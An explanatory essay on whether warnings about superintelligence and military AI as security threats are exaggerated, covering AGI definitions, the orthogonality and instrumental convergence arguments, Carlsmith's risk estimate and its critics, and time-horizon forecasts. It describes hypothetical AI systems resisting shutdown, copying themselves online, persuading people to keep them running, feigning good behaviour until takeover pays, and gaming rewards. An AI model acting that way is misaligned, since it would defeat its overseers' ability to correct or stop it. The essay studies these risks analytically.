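# Superintelligence and military AI as security threats, and whether the warnings are exaggerated

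## What is being claimed about superintelligence and military AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computer systems to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking, and nobody has built it yet. Armed forces already use military AI to sift intelligence and propose targets, and some weapons can select and attack a target by themselves.

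In Britain, warnings about AI now come from senior politicians and intelligence chiefs as well as campaigners. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). On 30 November Burnham warned that the development of AI could outpace human control, ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Five days later the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a similar warning in a speech, summarised in The Intellectualist's *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

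Critics reply that the danger is remote, overstated, or a distraction from harm that AI is doing now. The debate is hard to follow, partly because people mean different things by "the threat from AI" and by "exaggerated."

### The terms

An AI model is the computer program at the centre of an AI system. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models learn to do this from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by hand. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human involvement. Asked about flights, a model lists them, while an agent can also book one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms in much this way. It covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose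 models at any given time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technologies. Its users have never agreed on how capable a system must be to qualify, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects rival definitions, also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on another test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires only roughly median human ability on most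 cognitive tasks.

The term "superintelligence" also covers different levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They concede that a system that only reached expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably count as a weaker form. They also say that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physical limits and limits on what any computer can calculate would still apply.

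Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described two routes to it. In active loss of control, a system undermines human oversight, perhaps because it is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

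The phrase "loss of control" also covers very different amounts of harm. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) relay a three-level scale in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A deviation does little harm and is easy to interrupt. Bounded loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it. Strict loss of control does severe harm and is hard to end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, so a headline about an AI that "escaped" may describe a deviation that falls well short of that definition.

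Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI to cause it, for example in a cyber attack. The system may do exactly what its user wants. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most disasters, even very large ones, fall outside that definition because humanity would recover.

### Narrow and general ability

Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, which is easy to mistake for superintelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard. Below the levels in the table is level zero, for tools with no AI, such as a calculator.

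| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
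| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Stockfish plays chess better than any human, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Both are at the top of the performance scale, but they are narrow systems, and neither is a step towards a machine that could outwit a government. To be rated at a given level of general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT therefore stayed at level 1 in 2023, even though it could already write a competent short essay.

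The table's right-hand column is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The feats they list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Such models fit badly into a table with only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this objection in 2025, arguing that generality comes in degrees and proposing five of them.

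Progress toward AGI is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several of the ten. They think the lack of agreed measures is one reason people often underrate or overhype what AI can do, so confident claims that AGI is close or nowhere near call for caution.

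### Five claims

Public debate about AI and security runs together at least five claims.

1. Superintelligence may come soon. The usual reason is that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier AI models for serious risks, wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that there is evidence of this accelerating development. In the passage that Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces, AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, and whether it could reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human work.

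2. Superintelligence may escape human control. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised a version of this in October 2025, when he spoke of future autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood film plots.

3. The result could be human extinction. A former Defence Secretary, writing for RUSI, a defence research institute in London, likened the threat from superintelligence to nuclear war in scale. Experts are split. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

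4. Existing AI already helps attackers. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, according to Bengio and colleagues, who leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

5. Military use of AI kills people wrongly, or makes war likelier. Two kinds of technology are in play. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. A decision-support system gathers information and proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. The charge of wrongful killing concerns particular strikes. The charge about war concerns how rival states behave when they fear falling behind.

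The claims depend on one another less than speakers tend to imply. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can still think it would be uncontrollable, and someone who thinks it will never come can still worry about hackers using chatbots today or about military AI causing a bad strike. Extinction by superintelligence does depend on loss of control, because the danger comes from what a capable system with the wrong aims would do. But loss of control wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction, since people could suffer badly and survive.

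Speakers often take several steps of the argument at once. In one House of Lords speech, which Westminster Brief reproduces from the parliamentary record, a peer said that superintelligent machines "would not allow us to pull the plug out", mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, and asked the government to recognise an extinction threat and prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain. A listener might accept that the machines would stop us from switching them off and still want separate arguments for the extinction threat and the ban.

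The claims also rest on different sorts of evidence. Hacking with AI and mistaken strikes are near-term risks, meaning that existing systems could cause them. The escape of a superintelligence is a speculative risk, meaning that it depends on capabilities or behaviour no system has yet shown, not that it is unlikely.

As a working definition, an AI harm is a national security threat if it endangers the state's ability to protect its people, institutions or essential infrastructure. Helping somebody make a biological weapon would qualify, but much AI harm, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, is a safety problem or a matter for consumer law. British practice roughly follows this distinction. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, while AISI shares information about frontier models with its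 foreign counterparts, especially on national security. Loss of control is harder to classify as a security threat because it doesn't require an enemy. Even so, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) found politicians in London increasingly inclined to support such recognition.

### What "exaggerated" can mean

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Critics who call a warning exaggerated may dispute either the probability or the severity, or they may be making one of three other complaints.

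Calling a warning exaggerated may mean that the event is less likely than the warning suggests. This is easy to confuse with a complaint about the evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and rated the case overall as "weakly plausible". Their rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, most of which came from artificial test settings and from models released up to mid-2025. They did not estimate how likely loss of control is, so it is a mistake to quote the phrase as meaning "improbable" or to treat it as confirmation of the warning.

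A warning can also put the date too early. An event may be close to certain and still be forty years away, a delay that matters a great deal to a minister setting a budget but has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Or the speaker may overstate the harm, for instance by describing a severe but recoverable breakdown as the end of humanity.

The fourth complaint is that the proposed remedy, a prohibition, might not hold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, launched a statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories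 as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. The list is good evidence that many people share the worry, but not that a prohibition would hold, and someone can share all the signatories' fears and still doubt that it would. Burnham's government rejected the ban in September and was warning about loss of control by November.

Lastly, critics may mean that the warning serves the speaker. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and campaigners and security agencies need attention and money. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that people who work in ethics and policy probably tend to overestimate the threats from a new technology. He saw the opposite temptation in businesses and the military, which may "just talk" about ethics to carry on as before. Such interests don't make a claim false,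 but they are a reason to check the speaker's evidence more carefully.

A statement can be wrong on one of these counts and right on another. Early in 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. A peer then thanked the minister for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected" within the next couple of years, according to Westminster Brief. By leaving out "some experts" and "could" and moving the date closer, the peer overstated both the probability and the timing the minister had given, though the peer's date may yet prove right. The peer's position on the stakes was well supported. In November 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government had acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about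 superintelligence and said that its possible development "must be taken seriously".

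## Why might a superintelligent system be dangerous?

The main argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic has four steps, none of which assumes that the machine hates people. First, intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Second, whatever a system's aims are, it will usually achieve more of them with more resources, and nothing once someone has switched it off. Third, training may produce aims that nobody intended. Fourth, a system far more capable than people could win a conflict with them.

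When writers say that a superintelligent system "wants" or "seeks" something, they often mean that it works out which actions would lead to a result and then takes them, as a chess program does with checkmate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a system can behave strategically in this way whether or not it is conscious.

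### Intelligence and aims

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called the first step the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and argued that a possible mind exists at nearly every point. One of those minds would be a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

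Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The definition matters because of an older view, which Müller associates with Kant, that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. Bostrom replied that there may well be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but that a system could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which won't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent.

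A different objection comes from biology. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so intelligence always comes with values attached. On this view, a superintelligence that turned the Earth into paperclips, the standard example in this debate, would be highly unrealistic. But a wolf's intelligence also comes with values, and they don't stop it from killing sheep. The objection counts against minds with arbitrary goals, without showing that an artificial mind's values would include concern for people.

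The thesis is weaker than it sounds, because Bostrom was describing which minds are possible and said explicitly that he was not describing which are easy to build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends an even narrower version, that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. So the first step of the argument implies that we can't assume a very clever machine would be good because it was clever, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad one is.

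### Why different aims lead to the same means

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) described a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so if it plans ahead to win as many games as it can, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. By the same logic, it has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources from others. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would be useful to the robot for buying chess books and hiring tutors.

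Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people pursue money. According to the thesis, a few instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that later writers have added keeping one's options open.

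Giving a system a modest goal does not ensure that it will be safe. Suppose a system has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the system and no other action would serve its goal better, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom acknowledged that gathering resources has drawbacks, and that a system with rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by expanding. A system designed to calculate digits of pi may even find that cooperating with people works best. But he worried that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how the same system would behave if it were strong.

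### Aims that nobody intended

Developers shape a modern AI model's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common method, they reward the behaviour they like, and the training process adjusts the system to earn more reward. This can go wrong in at least two ways.

The reward used to train a system may not match what its developers want. In one experiment, a simulated agent earned reward for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Even if the reward is right, the system may learn the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes both cases but argues against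 the catastrophic conclusion.

Unintended aims can also be hard to spot. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning rewards what a system does, but the system's reasons stay largely unknown, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Current frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result.

### Why people might lose

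A superintelligent system whose aims conflicted with ours would work against attempts to stop it. Most technological disasters are passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith remarks, it isn't trying to spread.

A superintelligent system might also have large advantages over a human brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip runs at around two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software is also much easier to copy than a brain. These differences suggest that human ability is nowhere near the limit, though they don't show how well a machine would think.

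Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that someone could just unplug a superintelligent system. They argue that shutdown would defeat almost any aim it had, so the system would act early to prevent it. It could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, remains one of the clearest attempts to quantify the argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and split the question into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming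 the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the probabilities together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
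| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to about 0.05, or 5%.

The layout lets readers put in their own numbers, and a disagreement about just one of the six premises can change the product tenfold. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain can set it to 1, which raises the product to about 8%. Setting only the third premise to 1, on the view that safe systems will certainly be much harder to build, gives about 13%. Someone who thinks people would nearly always contain a trillion-dollar failure might cut the fifth premise from 40% to 10%, which lowers the product to 1.3%.

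In 2021, Carlsmith called his overall estimate "highly-unstable". His central estimate ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about, and when he put low-end and high-end values into every premise, he got a range of about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A well-known objection to multiplying probabilities in this way is that people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would be deadly, called this the Multiple Stage Fallacy. For example, six premises at 90% each give a result of 53%, while twelve give 28%, even if the extra six only spell out what the first six already assumed.

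People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, so it would be a mistake to judge the fifth premise with today's confidence in them. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Some writers therefore prefer a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show the separate ways a system can fail. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several writers who say that critics misread the case for catastrophe as a single chain of premises.

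Carlsmith accepted much of this. He described the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also reworked the argument with only three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide steps that all have to happen.

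He also had doubts about the danger, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### Would it really seek that much power?

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help many agents reach their goals. A stronger claim is that those agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

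His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once, and each goal limits what they will do to pursue the others.

Thorstad grants that training will probably leave AI systems misaligned to some degree. A system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he doubts that the misalignment would be bad enough for a system to accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of its goals. The bucket and keys examples come from very simple agents. Language models have learned a great deal about what people value, and he argues that this makes them much less likely to follow an instruction so literally that it causes disaster.

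Thorstad tested the point on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours so it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is decent evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with the means to act, since a system can know what people want without acting on it. Rendall and colleagues make the same distinction, and they cite current systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. Thorstad's objection counts heavily against the old picture of a genie that takes every wish literally. But a system could still understand what people want and have learned to pursue something else.

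The second argument Thorstad challenges is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can settle in state A or state B. Three different rewards can be assigned to "off", A and B in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. A patient agent whose rewards were assigned at random would therefore stay on two times out of three, because staying on leaves it more options.

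Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the network has eight states and the room still has two, a random assignment of rewards will put the highest one in the network eight times out of ten. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter the network and count sheep for ever, giving developers an easy and effective safety measure. A clever agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one, but in that case counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent would do.

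Thorstad also denies that trained agents get their values by anything like random reassignment. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the values he places on those two acts were swapped, he would become a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming one. A system that learned its values from reasonable, if imperfect, training would be in a similar position.

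The fullest reply so far is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. On three of the four definitions he tries, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth.

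He also proves that it has limits. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one quarter, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring about one outcome will take the second. No measure of power can therefore predict which option an agent with unknown goals will choose.

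Absolute power is different because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. So on Tarsney's analysis, instrumental convergence is most informative about a system with a good chance of near-total control, and much less informative about one with strong rivals, for which seizing power is risky and uses up resources. He concedes that he has not shown that real systems' goals would be anything like random, which is the assumption Thorstad attacks.

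Thorstad's criticism succeeds against the claim that nearly every superintelligence would try to take over. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which gives its third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, a probability of only 40%. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might cut that to 10%, which would lower Carlsmith's overall estimate to 1.3%. Thorstad would add that governments now treat this risk as a serious policy matter, and that so much concern needs an equally strong argument. Rendall and colleagues think the potential harm is so great that ignoring the danger would be foolish even if the warnings are probably unfounded. The two sides disagree here less about AI than about how strong an argument must be before anyone acts on it.

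### Is the idea too vague to reason about?

The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues interpret his question as an argument for discounting the threat, and they reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

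A related objection is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Müller complains that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that every mind can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparisons, since houses also vary in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it with a list of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. Carlsmith's six premises don't mention superintelligence and require only that a system beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

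Vagueness is a good reason to distrust detailed accounts of what a superintelligence would do, but not to dismiss the risk. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, a confident "yes" is no more reliable than a confident "no". Carlsmith's premises are careful by the standards of this debate, yet he says they are too imprecise for a prediction market to settle.

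### Does intelligence bring power over the physical world?

Carlsmith thinks AI could be dangerous, but he questions a popular argument for this view, which says that AI would dominate humans by being more intelligent, as humans dominate chimpanzees. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a lone human without any education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power depends on tools, institutions and knowledge that people have built up over many generations.

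Sceptics apply the same reasoning to machines. Even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before it changes anything, and factories take time to build, however intelligent the designer. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Most of the world's infrastructure was also built for human use, which would give people an advantage in a conflict.

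The usual argument is that an AI system would start with much of humanity's written knowledge, quite possibly an internet connection, and people it could pay, persuade or threaten. Rendall and colleagues describe how it might break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also relay a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, who has written on AI risk, that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Those governments could then provide people to do physical work for it.

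This reply shows that a superintelligence could be dangerous without a body, but not that it would defeat humanity. Building things in the physical world takes time and gives people a chance to notice. Carlsmith thought it plausible that failures would become more severe, with AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and that people would contain them and then tighten the rules. People have shown restraint before, for example over human cloning, and some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability to his fifth premise, that humanity as a whole would lose power.

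He saw several ways correction could fail. Careful developers might fall behind careless ones. A misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk. And if AI took over much of the work of improving AI, its abilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from early failures.

### When the system obeys

A system that did exactly what it was told could also be dangerous if the people giving the orders wanted to rule everyone else. Carlsmith left this possibility out of his risk estimate, which covers only systems that seek power against their designers' intentions.

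Rendall and colleagues report that some writers think the first state or private group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable because such a system could do so much to coerce and manipulate people. They are less convinced by his proposal that the United States stay well ahead of China, because an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

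Tyranny backed by AI might be worse than earlier tyrannies. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who will fire, officials who will collect taxes and engineers who will keep the electricity on, and regimes have fallen when enough of those people refused. If AI systems did the work, a ruler would need far fewer willing helpers, and the population would lose its oldest means of resistance. AI could also watch for dissent on a scale that no secret police force could match. Dictators eventually die and their successors often quarrel, but software does not age and could go on enforcing the same orders for as long as people or other machines maintained it. If such a regime were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died in the takeover.

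There are reasons to doubt that a small group could manage it. The group would need a large lead over its rivals, and some analysts think espionage would soon erase one. It would also face the same delays as a rebellious machine in turning ideas into factories and weapons, and other governments would have strong reasons to interfere.

Thorstad's main objection is much weaker if the system is obedient. He argues that defenders of the theory have not shown that AI systems would want total power, and remarks that very few people want it either, but those few people would be enough to make an obedient system dangerous.

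The two dangers also call for different safeguards. Better alignment techniques would make a system less likely to act against its operators, but would not stop the operators from using it against everyone else, and might make it a more reliable weapon. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Preventing people from using such a system to seize power would depend on more familiar protections, such as courts, elections and divided command, and on whether these still worked when leaders no longer needed many people to carry out their orders.

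## How soon could superintelligence arrive?

The threats from a superintelligence that rebels and from one that obeys both depend on a system that nobody has built. Some forecasters think someone could build it by the end of 2027, while others think present methods will never produce it. Forecasters can't directly measure how far away superintelligence is, so they measure something else and extrapolate.

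### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

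In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they leave out most of what people do at work, such as negotiating or deciding which problem is worth solving. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), people have cited METR's chart as proof that AGI and the apocalypse are near, but the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over or how likely an AI takeover is. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart shows only 50% success. That may be good enough for code that someone can test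 and run again, but not for work where one failure does serious damage.

The figures for long tasks are also rough. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is growing at a steady rate.

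AI does worse on the work that companies actually give it. OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths, at 80% success, that are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees, by the reckoning of Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam had no comparable figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which may be ahead of both. But the research institute Epoch AI also tried six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026),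 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Extending the line

A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, is 74 times the current 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in 22 months, in October 2028. The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times and with a target of ten working years.

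| Doubling time | Basis | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate in January 2026, using models since 2024 | May 2028 | March 2029 |
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate in November 2026 | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | METR's estimate in January 2026, using models since 2019 | March 2030 | January 2032 |
| 12 months | An assumed slowdown | February 2033 | June 2036 |

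The forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If today's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the October 2028 date would be only about four months later.

None of these is a date for superintelligence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also say people strongly disagree about how much the trend should speed up as models improve.

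Even short-term forecasts are hard. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

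### AI that builds AI

The main reason to expect progress to outrun the trend is recursive self-improvement. A company would use its current model to write code and run experiments, which would help its researchers get more done, so the next model would be better or arrive sooner. Each new model would take over more of the work, until AI did nearly all of it and the number of human researchers no longer limited the pace.

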